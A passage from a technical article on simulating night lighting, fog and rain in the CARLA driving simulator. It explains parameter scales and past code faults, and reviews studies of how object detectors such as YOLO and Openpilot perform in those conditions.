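The lamp code also leaves out shadows, because each light sits inside the model of the lamp head, which would otherwise block it. A pedestrian behind a parked van therefore gets the same lamplight as one in the open, which should make night detection a little too easy. The code removes the profiles that shape each lamp's beam too, because at least one blocked nearly all the light. Real street lamps spread their light along the road, so the bright and dark patches in CARLA may not match those under a particular real lamp.

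The code multiplies small stored values by 10,000 for building lights but by only 1,000 for street lamps, so the same small value makes a building light ten times stronger than a street lamp. A tester should check a few night frames for signs or windows that are brighter than the street.

### Many sun angles, one night

Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) ran into a different problem with CARLA's nights in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*. They were designing patterns to hide a car from detectors in varied weather. Their first dataset combined sun altitudes of -90, -30, 30 and 90 degrees with four fog densities. For each of the 16 combinations, they placed the car at 20 random locations and photographed it from 128 viewpoints, which gave 40,960 images.

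They then noticed that the scene stays dark whenever the sun's altitude is below 0 degrees. Altitudes of -90 and -30 degrees gave the same night, so the 16 combinations contained only 12 different conditions. In their next dataset, they kept -90 degrees as the only night setting and used 10, 45 and 90 degrees for the day.

They used a version of CARLA on Unreal Engine 4. The graded twilight in the newer code adds some distinct conditions below the horizon, but only for sweeps with small steps:

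| Sweep from -90° to 90° | Altitudes rendered | Distinct conditions if every negative altitude is equally dark | Distinct conditions with graded twilight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 10° | 19 | 11 | 11 |
| Steps of 1° | 181 | 92 | 101 |

A sweep of the sun's altitude in 10-degree steps goes straight from 0 to -10 degrees, where twilight has already ended. Random sampling isn't much better. If a tester samples altitudes uniformly from -90 to 90 degrees, only about 6 percent fall in the twilight between 0 and -10, and about 44 percent fall below -10.

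The table treats all sun angles of -10 degrees and below as one night, which is not quite accurate for the newer code. As the sun sinks from -20 to -90 degrees, the moon climbs from 20 degrees to directly overhead, and its direct light on a flat road rises from 0.17 to 0.5 lux. This increase is too small to notice under street lamps that provide about 31 lux. On an unlit road, though, direct moonlight triples, and a tester might mistake the effect of the higher moon for that of a "deeper" night.

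Changing the azimuth at night has the same weakness, because it only moves the moon. Vassilev and colleagues' grid combines its single night altitude with three azimuths, so it probably produces three nearly identical night conditions.

A better plan is to sample twilight at every degree or two of sun altitude, use a single altitude for full night, and vary the artificial lights. Street lamps on or off, combined with headlights off, on low beam or on high beam, give six distinct night conditions.

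Sweeping the brightness of street lamps needs more care because the current code treats any value below 1,000 as thousands of lumens and divides values of 1 million or more by 500. Lowering the setting from 1,000 to 900 lumens therefore raises the output to 900,000 lumens. If a tester dims the lamps step by step, the detector might seem to recover in near darkness when the street is in fact brightly lit.

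### How much detection drops after dark

Results from real streets give a rough idea of how a simulated night should affect a detector. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) tests detectors on day and night images from EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes from European cities. It reports the log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several levels of false alarms. This rate rose from 14 percent by day to 20 percent at night for a detector from the Pedestron collection, and from 15 to 19 percent for a YOLO detector. Neither detector was specially trained for night.

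Ma, Zhong and Shi (2025), in *ICanC*, report a far larger drop. Their camera system detected 100 percent of pedestrians by day, 25 percent at night, and 100 percent at night with a flashlight on. Lidar detection fell only to 87.5 percent in the dark. All the percentages are multiples of 12.5, so there may have been as few as eight observations per condition. In that case, the 95 percent confidence interval for the night camera result runs from about 7 to 59 percent.

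The two results are compatible, because city streets usually have lamps. The flashlight result suggests that the main problem was the lack of light on the pedestrian rather than some other property of night scenes. If a detector misses nearly every pedestrian on a simulated street with working lamps, the tester should check the lamps and the exposure before concluding that the detector is at fault. The same result would be much less surprising on an unlit simulated road.

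CARLA studies give less detailed evidence about night than about fog or rain, partly because they often include only one night setting. Guo put the sun 45 degrees below the horizon, and Beck and colleagues tested Openpilot in one night condition with headlights. With a single setting, researchers can't separate the effect of darkness from that of a particular lamp brightness.

Wang and colleagues' CARLA highway dataset has scenes by day, at night under artificial lighting, and at night with headlights alone. They built it to test an ordinary camera together with an *event camera*, whose pixels report changes in brightness within microseconds. An event camera largely avoids motion blur but barely registers a stationary car. An ordinary camera can capture a stationary car if there is enough light, so a stopped car on an unlit highway is hard to detect with either camera.

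Scores that average over classes can hide the effect of night. *WorkIng* (2026) tests three-dimensional detection in highway work zones, on real day and night images and on images from CARLA. The night scores leave out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians because the night recordings contain too few of them. If three common classes score 0.6 and three rare ones 0.2, the mean average precision is 0.4. Leaving out the rare classes raises it to 0.6 without any improvement in the detector. A night score can therefore look as good as a day score even though it doesn't measure pedestrian detection.

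*WorkIng* reports a mean average precision in CARLA of 0.97 and 0.93 for two systems that use lidar, and 0.56 for PETR, which uses only cameras. All three were trained on CARLA images and tested on other CARLA images. The scores therefore measure how well a system can learn CARLA's version of a work zone, whereas a sweep usually tests how an existing detector performs in conditions it wasn't trained on.

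### Cars with their lights off

At night, a detector may rely on a car's lamps more than on its shape. *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021) describes systems that find vehicles by their headlamps and rear lights. It also cites a study in which drivers noticed oncoming vehicles 1.7 seconds before a camera system did. Two cars approaching each other, both at 30 miles per hour, get about 46 metres closer in that time. Drivers can use the light that an oncoming car casts on the road before the car comes into view, but these detectors need its lamps to be visible.

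In CARLA, vehicle lights are off by default. Street lamps may come on at sunset, but traffic stays dark until a script switches its lights on. A sweep that misses this step tests whether the detector can find unlit cars, which is a useful test for broken-down vehicles but a poor one for ordinary traffic. The car carrying the camera also needs its headlights on, or only street lamps and moonlight will light the pedestrians ahead.

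Headlight brightness is also doubtful. CARLA's vehicle code multiplies the headlights' stored value of about 30 by 100,000, giving about 3 million. According to a comment in the code, millions of lumens were needed to make a visible patch of light on the road under the old daylight exposure. A real low beam produces roughly 1,000 to 2,000 lumens. The street lamps have since returned to a realistic scale, but the headlight multiplier has stayed. If the values are in lumens, as the comment implies, a headlight in the current code is 150 to 250 times stronger than a street lamp, while a real headlight is considerably weaker than a street lamp.

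Headlights that strong would make pedestrians in the beam far too easy to detect. If the camera uses automatic exposure, they could also make everything outside the beam look darker. A tester can place a grey card 20 metres ahead, measure its brightness with the headlights on and off, and lower the multiplier until the result matches measurements from a real car.

### Beam shape and reflective materials

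A low beam has a sharp upper edge that protects oncoming drivers from glare, and it reaches further along the near side of the road. A pedestrian at the near kerb therefore gets more light than one at the far kerb, and their legs get more light than their face. CARLA reproduces some of this pattern because it keeps the beam profiles of its headlights, though not those of its street lamps.

BeamNG, another driving simulator, gives more control. BeamNG's *Vehicle Light Bulbs* lists separate headlight patterns for left-hand-drive, right-hand-drive and American cars. A pattern for the wrong side of the road would send more light towards oncoming traffic. According to BeamNG's *Physically Based Lighting*, version 0.39 also puts headlights, street lamps and camera exposure on one scale of real units, which should prevent mismatches like the one in CARLA. *ISETHDR* (2024), a dataset of physically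 simulated driving scenes, also controls the beam angles of its lamps.

Fixed beam patterns can't reproduce every modern headlight. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) describes high beams made of many separate segments. A camera detects other vehicles, and the system turns off the segments that would dazzle their drivers. A missed detection in such a car changes the lighting in the next frame, so a sweep of still images with a fixed beam can't test the whole system.

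Road signs and safety vests are harder to simulate because they are *retroreflective*, which means they send light back towards its source in a narrow cone instead of scattering it in all directions. A camera behind the windscreen is close enough to the headlights to catch much of that light. White paint that reflects 80 percent of incoming light has a luminance of about 0.25 candelas per square metre for each lux it receives. Reflective sign material might reach 250, a thousand times more.

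The standard materials in Unreal Engine don't model retroreflection, which sends light from the headlights back toward the car. Unless the artists who made a map imitated the effect, a stop sign in CARLA's headlights looks like painted metal. A detector may therefore miss a sign at night in the simulator even though the same sign would shine brightly on a real road. The same applies to a road worker in a reflective vest, but not to a pedestrian in a dark coat, so night results for ordinary pedestrians are more useful than those for signs. A real sign can also be so bright that its lettering turns white in the image, and a CARLA sweep won't reveal that failure.

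Oncoming headlights cause the same kind of glare as a low sun, and CARLA leaves out the same parts of it. CARLA does draw a glow around the lamps, but the glow depends on the simulated headlight brightness, which may not be realistic. To measure the glow's effect, a tester can put a pedestrian beside an oncoming car and render the scene with the headlights on and off, using a fixed exposure. If the detector misses the pedestrian only when the headlights are on, the tester should repeat the test at a realistic brightness before calling it a glare failure.

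## Fog

Fog hides objects because water droplets in the air scatter light. They send some of the object's light away from the camera, and they send daylight from elsewhere into it, which lays a grey veil over the picture. Most fog models combine both effects in one formula, Koschmieder's law, which gives the brightness *I* of each pixel:

I = J × t + A × (1 - t), with t = exp(-βd)

*J* is the brightness on a clear day, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance in metres and *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through. The attenuation coefficient *β* measures how thick the fog is.

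The *meteorological optical range* is the distance at which *t* has fallen to 5 percent, which is -ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses this formula and the official definition of fog, a visibility below 1 kilometre, so fog begins at a β of about 0.003 per metre. If the optical range is 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre, and an object 30 metres away keeps exp(-0.06 × 30), or about 17 percent, of its contrast.

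That 17 percent applies to an object seen against the fog, such as a dark van against a grey horizon. Against the road, the relative contrast falls much further because the fog brightens both the object and the road. The dark jacket and asphalt from the exposure example have pixel values of 59 and 90 on a clear day. At 30 metres in this fog, they would be about 173 and 174 if the fog is half as bright as the camera's white level.

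On a clear day, doubling an object's distance halves its width in the image but leaves its contrast unchanged. In fog, its contrast also drops, from 17 percent at 30 metres to 2.7 percent at 60. Fog affects the detection of small objects more than large ones at the same distance because the detector has fewer faint pixels to combine. With the camera described earlier, a car at 30 metres spans 58 pixels and a pedestrian half a metre wide spans 16. *EDCST*, which tests image classification and not detection, reports that large objects such as vehicles kept over 75 percent performance in fog while smaller ones lost more. Patchy fog reduced accuracy by 19.1 percent and uniform fog by 6.8 percent. CARLA's standard fog has no patches, so a sweep with it leaves out the more harmful kind.

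The 5 percent in the definition is based on human eyesight. A detector that needs 20 percent of the original contrast would work only up to 54 percent of the optical range (ln 0.2 / ln 0.05), which is 27 metres in the example.

### CARLA's fog slider in metres

The current weather code in CARLA multiplies the fog density setting (0 to 100) by 0.001 and passes the result to Unreal Engine's height fog, so the maximum engine density is 0.1. According to the setting's description, this is too thin for the haze that heavy rain produces. An older script, stored with the map files, divided the setting by 100, which made the fog ten times denser.

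The engine's shader shows how density becomes attenuation. *Implementing Exponential Height Fog in a Custom Shader*, a thread on Unreal's forum, includes a copy of the code. For a level view, the share of light that gets through is 2 to the power of minus 0.69 times density times distance. The factor 0.69 (ln 2) comes from the way the code adds up the fog along the line of sight. The engine measures distance in centimetres and divides the density setting by 1,000 before the shader uses it. For an engine density *D* and a distance *d* in metres, that gives

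t = 2^(-0.069 × D × d)

so β is about 0.048 × *D* and the optical range is about 62/*D* metres.

| Fog density in CARLA | Optical range, older script | Optical range, current code |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,247 m | 12,470 m |
| 15 | 416 m | 4,157 m |
| 25 | 249 m | 2,494 m |
| 40 | 156 m | 1,559 m |
| 50 | 125 m | 1,247 m |
| 60 | 104 m | 1,039 m |
| 75 | 83 m | 831 m |
| 100 | 62 m | 624 m |

These values are calculations, not measurements. They assume that the camera is near the base of the fog and that the fog starts at the lens.

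In the current code, settings below about 62 do not meet the official definition of fog, and the thickest fog matches a setting of 10 in the older script. At the maximum setting, an object 50 metres away keeps 79 percent of its contrast, so a detector could pass the whole sweep from 0 to 100 without being tested in dense fog. A tester can raise the multiplier, "carla.Weather.FogDensityScale", from 0.001 to about 0.0125 to get an optical range of 50 metres at the maximum setting.

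Equal steps on the slider also change visibility by very different amounts. With the older script, raising the slider from 5 to 10 cuts the optical range from 1,247 to 624 metres, while going from 95 to 100 cuts it from 66 to 62.

It isn't certain which conversion the Unreal Engine 4 line uses. According to a code comment, the older script's fog values come from CARLA's "old small towns", which suggests that they came from the Unreal Engine 4 line. Studies from before December 2024 therefore probably had the denser fog, and the visibilities given for them below are based on that assumption.

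### Fog distance, falloff and lamps

The *fog distance* setting creates a fog-free zone around the camera, and the shader applies fog only to the distance beyond it. If the optical range is 50 metres and the fog starts at 20, an object at 30 metres keeps 55 percent of its contrast instead of 17 percent. Real fog starts at the windscreen, so a realistic sweep leaves this setting at 0. The older script confused metres with centimetres, so a fog distance of 20 metres started the fog 20 centimetres from the camera. It also removed all fog beyond 1 kilometre, so distant buildings looked sharp behind a hazy street. The current code corrects both errors.

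*Falloff* controls how quickly the fog thins with height. By the engine's scaling, the density halves every 10/falloff metres, so at CARLA's default of 0.2 it halves every 50 metres. A road 25 metres above the base of the fog then has an optical range about 1.4 times longer than a road at the base, so results from a hilly map will vary with location. At a falloff of 5, the density halves every 2 metres, so the fog is thinner at the height of a truck's camera than at the height of a car's. The current weather code sets the density and fog distance but leaves falloff to the older script, so testers should check that changing falloff changes the picture.

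According to Epic Games' *Exponential Height Fog in Unreal Engine*, the engine uses one fog colour for the half of the scene facing the sun and another for the opposite half. Cameras on two cars driving in opposite directions on the same foggy road can therefore record fog of different colours.

Street lamps and headlights don't light up height fog. That effect requires *volumetric fog*, an optional computation of the fog's density and lighting at every point in view, described in Epic Games' *Volumetric Fog in Unreal Engine*. Without it, headlights form no visible beams and scatter no light back at the driver. CARLA's scattering intensity, which controls how much light contributes to volumetric fog, is 0 by default.

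### Openpilot in thickening fog

The most detailed fog sweep in CARLA is in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, the Openpilot study by Beck and colleagues. They replayed one recorded approach to a stationary ambulance 95 times, raising the fog density from 5 to 100 percent, about one percentage point per run. Below roughly 40 percent, the fog had little effect on Openpilot's distance estimates. Above that, Openpilot overestimated the distance to the ambulance, and the error grew linearly with fog density.

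Fog may cause this error because it makes a near vehicle look as faint as a distant one does in clear air. People judge distance partly by haze, and a neural network trained on ordinary driving videos could have learned to do the same. Beck and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

They also estimated that collisions would become unavoidable at fog levels above 60 percent. They based this on the distance errors from the replayed approach and the relationship they had found between such errors and near-collisions on the rollers; no car drove in fog that thick, real or simulated. That relationship comes from nine averages, all at fog levels of 15 percent or less, so the 60 percent figure is an extrapolation.

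All 95 runs also used CARLA's heaviest rain, which might have degraded the image enough for moderate fog to affect detection. Without rain, the decline could start at a higher fog density. The vehicle also matters, because a black sedan contrasts more strongly with grey fog than a pale one does, but Beck and colleagues ran the fog series only with the ambulance.

With the older script's conversion, 40 percent corresponds to an optical range of 156 metres and 60 percent to 104 metres. An ambulance 50 metres away would keep 38 percent of its contrast at the 40 percent setting, where the decline begins, and 24 percent at the 60 percent setting, where collisions become likely. A detector could plausibly start to perform poorly at these contrast levels. In the current code, the same sweep would stop at an optical range of 624 metres. Openpilot's results would probably stay flat from 5 to 100 percent,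 and a tester might conclude that fog doesn't affect it.

### How much depends on training

In *Improving the Perception of Objects Under Daylight Foggy Conditions* (*Vehicles*, 2024), Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl trained a separate detector for each of five fog densities (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent), using automatically labelled CARLA images. Precision and recall improved across the object classes when a detector was tested at the density it was trained on, and performance dropped significantly when the densities differed.

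The levels are less evenly spaced than they look. By the older conversion, they correspond to clear air and optical ranges of 249, 125, 83 and 62 metres. No level covers the thinner fog between 249 metres and 1 kilometre, and the two thickest levels are only 21 metres apart.

Two of the same researchers later repeated the experiment with fog defined by β. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, started from real street images recorded by Waymo's cars. A neural network estimated the distance of every pixel, and Koschmieder's law added the fog. They trained one copy of the detector YOLOv12m on clear images and one on each of four fog levels, then tested every copy on every level. Recall for objects within 100 metres included these results, with β converted to optical range:

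| Training images | Clear | 100 m | 50 m | 33 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.363 | 0.276 | 0.196 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Fog, 50 m | 0.307 | 0.320 | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.242 |
| Fog, 25 m | 0.224 | 0.256 | 0.257 | 0.243 | 0.232 |

The detector trained on clear images lost almost four-fifths of its recall in the thickest fog. The one trained on 50-metre fog lost only about a fifth, although its recall on clear days was lower to begin with. It also did slightly better in the thickest fog than the detector trained on that fog. Chaar and Weidl suggest that extreme fog destroys too much of the image to be useful for training, and that three detectors, for clear air, light fog and moderate fog, might be enough.

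This comparison helps separate detector failures from cases where the weather has hidden the object. The best fog-trained detector reached a recall of 0.254 in the thickest fog, so at least 17 of every 100 objects there were still detectable but missed by the clear-trained detector.

Fog added to a photograph by a formula is easier to see through than real fog, because the formula fades the photograph's noise along with the scene. A real camera adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog. A detector can therefore learn to use faint differences in the synthetic images that noise would hide in real ones. CARLA's fog has the same weakness because its simulated camera adds little noise.

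### Detectors in measured fog and rain

Few datasets contain real fog with a known visibility. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives the lack of visibility labels in real datasets as a reason for using artificial fog. An exception is the MuFoRa dataset, recorded in an indoor test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (2025), Fadl, Schön and colleagues describe filling the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recording for about ten minutes while it rose to 100 metres. They repeated this with a car, a pedestrian dummy and a ball at ten distances from 5 to 50 metres.

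They tested two detectors trained on everyday photographs, YOLO11x and DETR, and discarded detections with a confidence below 0.5. For the pedestrian dummy, they list these confidence scores:

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |
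| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | Missed | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | Missed | 0.87 |

At a visibility of 10 metres, a dummy 10 metres away should have only 5 percent of its contrast left, yet both detectors found it with high confidence. A pedestrian that close fills a large part of the image, and a large shape can remain detectable at very low contrast. The air between the camera and the dummy may also have been clearer than the air at the instrument, which measures visibility at only one spot. The fog drifted as it touched the cold floor and walls, so Fadl and colleagues took their fog images from periods of at least 30 seconds to even out the variation.

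In heavy rain, DETR still found the dummy at distances where YOLO11x missed it. Fadl and colleagues suggest that DETR benefits from comparing all parts of the image with one another. But DETR gives higher scores even in dry air, so the same threshold of 0.5 is more lenient for it. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to produce the same number of false alarms. Reflections on the wet floor might also have lowered the scores for the car.

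Some of the evidence is weak. Every score in the table is for the same dummy, and the 20 images for each rain setting and distance are nearly identical, so each rain score is close to a single observation. The hall also has no wind or dust. But these visibilities are in metres, so other testers can try to reproduce them in a simulator, which they can't do with a fog density of 40 percent.

### Where the 40 percent threshold comes from

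The number 40 in the Openpilot result depends on CARLA's scale, and changing one multiplier in CARLA's code would make it 4 or 400 without any change to Openpilot. The threshold in metres could be a property of Openpilot, but only for that ambulance, in that rain and on that approach.

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) tested six detectors on real street images with artificial fog, at visibilities from 750 down to 30 metres, and describes the effect of fog as linear. The openpilot study used a different score and a different scale, so its flat stretch below 40 percent does not necessarily contradict this result. For example, a straight line plotted against β becomes a curve when plotted against visibility.

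To measure the fog in CARLA, a tester can place a black card and a white card side by side at several distances, capture them with manual exposure, undo the tone curve and gamma, and record each card's brightness. The fog adds the same amount of light to both cards, so that light cancels out of the difference between them. If the difference is 0.60 at 10 metres and 0.15 at 50 metres, β is ln(0.60/0.15)/40, or 0.035 per metre, and the optical range is 86 metres. With cards at three or more distances, the logarithm of the difference should fall linearly with distance. If it doesn't, the scene may have a fog-free zone, or the engine may be capping the fog's opacity, which its shader allows.

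Another option is to add the fog after rendering instead of using CARLA's own. *FogDrive* (2026) renders clear CARLA scenes and then adds fog with Koschmieder's law, using the exact distances from CARLA's depth camera. Its three levels have optical ranges of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Running Openpilot on both kinds of fog would show whether the optical range at which its estimates start to fail depends on how CARLA draws fog. If this threshold differs between the two, something other than visibility is involved, such as the colour of the fog. Running a second detector on the same frames would show whether the threshold is specific to Openpilot. Chaar and Weidl's results suggest that the threshold depends at least partly on training.

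Fog can look unrealistic even when its optical range is correct. Gupta (2024), in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, notes that methods for adding artificial weather commonly overlook the scene's lighting. *SynFog* (2024) compared simulated images with photographs from a real fog chamber at the same measured densities. As the fog thickened, the colour channels in a detailed simulation of light and camera followed the real ones, while those from the simple formula did not. CARLA's height fog is closer to the simple formula. The comparison covers brightness and colour but not detection, so it is unclear how much the difference would affect a detector.

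To check a threshold on real roads, testers need to know the visibility during each recording, which most cars can't measure directly. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) describes how to calculate β from images taken by a moving pair of cameras. Testers could use this method to sort real foggy drives by optical range and see whether a detector starts to fail at the same range as in the simulator.

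## Rain, wet roads and drops on the lens

Rain changes a camera image in four ways. Falling drops leave streaks, distant rain merges into a grey veil, wet ground looks darker and reflects light, and drops settle on the lens or the windscreen. A score for "heavy rain" is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which of these effects the images contained.

The length and brightness of a rain streak depend on the shutter time. A drop 2 millimetres across falls at about 6.5 metres per second. During an exposure of 1/200 second it moves 3.3 centimetres, which at a distance of 5 metres spans about 6 pixels in the 1,920-pixel-wide image of the earlier examples. At 1/30 second the streak is about 42 pixels long but nearly seven times fainter, because the drop spends a smaller share of the exposure in front of each point. In both cases the drop is in a different place by the next frame.

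Further away, the streaks are too fine to see individually and the rain acts like thin fog. A common formula for natural rain gives an attenuation coefficient of 0.312 × *R*^0.67 per kilometre, where *R* is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. At 100 millimetres per hour, an extreme downpour, the optical range is about 440 metres and an object 50 metres away keeps 71 percent of its contrast, far more than it would in dense fog.

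Wet asphalt reflects less diffuse light than dry asphalt. If its reflectance falls from 10 to 5 percent, a dark jacket that reflects 4 percent is only 20 percent darker than the road, down from 60 percent when dry. The water also mirrors the sky, lamps and vehicles, so an upside-down image of a car can appear beneath it.

A drop on the windscreen is out of focus, so it blurs a much larger patch of the image than it would cover in focus. A 2-millimetre drop 10 centimetres in front of a lens with a 3-millimetre opening affects a patch about 48 pixels across, the width of a car 36 metres away. At the centre of the patch, the drop intercepts 44 percent of the light from the scene behind it and replaces some of that with light from other directions. Unlike a streak, a drop can stay in the same place until the wiper passes.

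### Which effect does the most harm

Each available test mixes or omits some of the four effects, so any ranking is partly a judgement. Hasirlioglu and Riener (2019) best isolate the effect of drops in the air, in *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions*. They photographed a dummy car 10 metres away in an indoor rain hall at CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, first dry and then in rain of 100 millimetres per hour. They kept the camera outside the rain because some of their other sensors weren't waterproof, so no water could reach the lens.

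The classification score for the car fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The box around it moved 13 pixels left and grew by 6 percent. Edge strength in the car's part of the image, which the detector relied on, fell by 49 percent. The wet floor produced a clear mirror image of the car in the lidar data but only a weak one in the camera image.

The test covered one car in one pair of conditions, with a detector trained on 233 photographs of vehicle rears. At 30 metres the detector produced only false detections even without rain, so the test can't be used to measure how the harm grows with distance. The spray may also have been more opaque than natural rain, because the nozzles made many small drops. At a given rainfall rate, the light that drops block is proportional to 1/(diameter × speed), so 1-millimetre drops, which fall at about 4 metres per second, block roughly three times as much as 2-millimetre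 drops. By the formula for natural rain, the veil should have removed only about 7 percent of the car's contrast at 10 metres.

Hasirlioglu and Riener also cite a laboratory test by Duthon and colleagues of how rain affects the corners that a simple image-processing method detects. Rain of about 40 millimetres per hour barely affected them, but about 130 millimetres per hour affected them strongly. Moderate rain in the air may therefore do little harm on its own.

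Drops on the glass are probably the most harmful of the four, because one drop can cover a whole pedestrian for many frames in a row. This judgement is based on optics, because none of these tests measured detection with drops on the glass alone. The evidence of harm is strongest for falling rain. The veil should matter mainly for distant objects. By day, wet ground probably matters least for detection, although it roughly doubles the stopping distance in the formula given earlier. At night, reflections of lamps and headlights could change this ranking.

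### How CARLA draws rain

In the Unreal Engine 5 code, CARLA gives each camera its own box of falling particles, which moves and turns with the camera. The box is 40 metres wide and reaches from 10 metres behind the camera to 40 metres in front. Each camera records only its own rain, so two cameras on the same car record different drops. This matters for a system that compares the two views to judge distance.

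In CARLA, a car 80 metres away has no more simulated rain in front of it than one at 40 metres. Real rain continues all the way to the object and adds a veil, which the tester has to simulate with fog. By the formula for natural rain, the maximum fog density in the current code only matches the veil of rain falling at about 59 millimetres per hour.

| Effect | What controls it in CARLA | Main difference from real rain |
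|---|---|---|
| Streaks | Precipitation | They end about 40 metres ahead |
| Veil | Fog density | Rain doesn't add it |
| Wet ground | Precipitation deposits and wetness | It can stay dry in heavy rain |
| Drops on the lens | Precipitation | An image effect that can't gather light from outside the frame |

The last difference is large because a real drop bends light from a field of view of about 165 degrees, according to work that Hasirlioglu and Riener cite, whereas an effect that CARLA applies to the finished picture can use only what is in that picture. A real drop can therefore be bright even in front of a dark object.

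The streaks have a fixed brightness and opacity, whatever the camera's shutter time. All the drops fall at 10 metres per second, faster than the largest real raindrops, which reach about 9. Drizzle should fall much more slowly.

CARLA's rain is not calibrated in millimetres per hour. The code multiplies the precipitation setting to get a "rain density", which has no unit and reaches about 4,700 at the maximum. If that number is drops per second, as is usual for particle effects in the engine, it means 2.4 drops per second on each square metre of the rain box. With 2-millimetre drops, that would be about 0.04 millimetres of rain per hour. A real downpour of 100 millimetres per hour would have thousands of such drops per square metre every second. CARLA's rain looks heavy because each streak is easy to see.

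Precipitation darkens the sky only when cloudiness is above 80. A script that raises precipitation but leaves cloudiness at 0 produces a downpour in full sunshine, with hard shadows that are rare in real heavy rain.

The drops are random, so two renderings of the same rainy scene differ, and a tester should score several frames at each setting rather than one. If the camera jumps more than 20 metres, the code stops the rain and restarts it at the new position. The new drops start about 4 metres above the camera, so they take about half a second to reach the road, or roughly 11 frames at 20 frames per second.

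### Rain that did not follow the car

For a time, the code that moves the rain with the cameras never ran in CARLA's Unreal Engine 5 line, because a developer had saved the weather object with its per-frame updates switched off. According to a comment in CARLA's weather code, no rain volume followed the cameras as a result. The current code switches the updates on when the simulation starts.

A sweep's results in such a version would have depended on the script. The current code also places the rain whenever the weather changes. If the faulty version did the same, a stationary camera would have recorded normal rain, but a car driving at 30 miles per hour would have left the box after 3 seconds. In a test like the approach to the stop sign, the car would have started in rain and reached the sign in dry air. If the script created a camera after setting the weather, that camera might have recorded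 no falling rain.

The puddles and the darker sky did not depend on these updates, and the lens effect probably didn't either, so the images would still have looked rainy at a glance. A detector could have kept almost the same score from 0 to 100 percent precipitation, and the tester might have reported that it was robust to rain.

A separate fault meant that the road wetness setting had almost no visible effect. One part of the program converted the setting from a 0–100 scale to a 0–1 scale, and the road material then divided it by 100 again, so a wetness of 90 became 0.009. Puddles worked correctly. With both faults present, a sweep of "rain on a wet road" would mostly have tested puddles under a grey sky.

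The direction of travel could also affect how much rain was ahead of the car. Earlier code did not turn the rain box with the camera, so the box's long side always pointed the same way on the map. At the same precipitation setting, a car driving in that direction had 40 metres of rain ahead of it, while a car driving the opposite way had 10.

Taking the lens effect off the list of active effects doesn't remove it from cameras that already exist, so the current code explicitly removes it when the rain stops. Without that step, a sweep from heavy rain down to none could have kept the effect in its dry images.

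The code comments give no dates for these fixes. To check an installed version, a tester can set deposits and wetness to 0, drive for ten seconds in full rain with manual exposure, and look for streaks in the last frames.

### YOLO detectors from dry to 100 millimetres per hour

In 2023, a team of researchers avoided CARLA's precipitation setting and drew raindrops onto finished CARLA images. They took the number of drops from earlier experiments that compared artificial rain images with real ones at 10, 15, 25 and 30 millimetres per hour. Those experiments gave a straight-line relationship:

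rainfall rate = 0.03 × number of drops in the image + 3.88

A rain rate of 30 needs about 870 drops, and a rate of 100 needs about 3,200. The team used the line for rates up to 100, so seven of their ten rain levels are beyond the measured range.

They recorded a 20-second drive on CARLA's Town04 map, took 200 frames and tested them dry and at every rate from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. The frames contained 838 appearances of cars, 350 of people, 67 of bicycles and 10 of a motorcycle. They ran three versions of YOLO, all trained on everyday photographs, and calculated the average precision for each class:

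| Detector | Cars, dry | Cars, 100 mm/h | People, dry | People, 100 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 0.640 | 0.424 | 0.771 | 0.469 |
| YOLOv5x | 0.652 | 0.452 | 0.738 | 0.427 |
| YOLOv7x | 0.669 | 0.460 | 0.731 | 0.510 |

The scores fell gradually as the rain increased. Compared with dry conditions, they fell by 31 to 34 percent for cars, 30 to 42 percent for people and 24 to 26 percent for bicycles. The motorcycle score fell to almost 0, but there was only one motorcycle, which appeared just ten times and was close in colour to the background. In some frames the detector labelled raindrops as people, so part of the loss came from false detections.

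This is useful evidence that drops in the image can seriously harm detection by themselves, since the procedure doesn't wet the road or add haze that thickens with distance. It doesn't distinguish falling drops from drops on the glass, but the formula came from work on heavy rain that blocks the sensor, which suggests something closer to drops on the glass.

The team checked the virtual images by running the same detectors on KITTI's real street images. Without rain, the detectors scored about 0.15 lower for cars in CARLA than on KITTI and about 0.18 higher for people. The team considered this close enough. But the gap for cars is almost three-quarters as large as the whole drop in score from dry conditions to rain of 100 millimetres per hour, so the drop may be a different size on real roads. The 838 cars are also repeated views of only six vehicles.

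### Streaks that depend on the camera

*SCOPE* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) uses a more physical model of rain. The dataset contains 17,600 frames from 44 traffic scenarios in CARLA and is intended for vehicles that share what they detect. Separate programs add the rain to the recorded images.

The first program uses CARLA's depth image to rebuild the scene in 3D and places falling drops between the camera and the background. It adjusts the length of each streak to the shutter time, focal length, aperture and distance. A drop behind a parked van stays hidden, and rain can extend beyond CARLA's 40-metre limit. The second program puts drops on the lens or windscreen and traces the light through them, including reflections. Testers can change the size, colour and falling angle of the drops.

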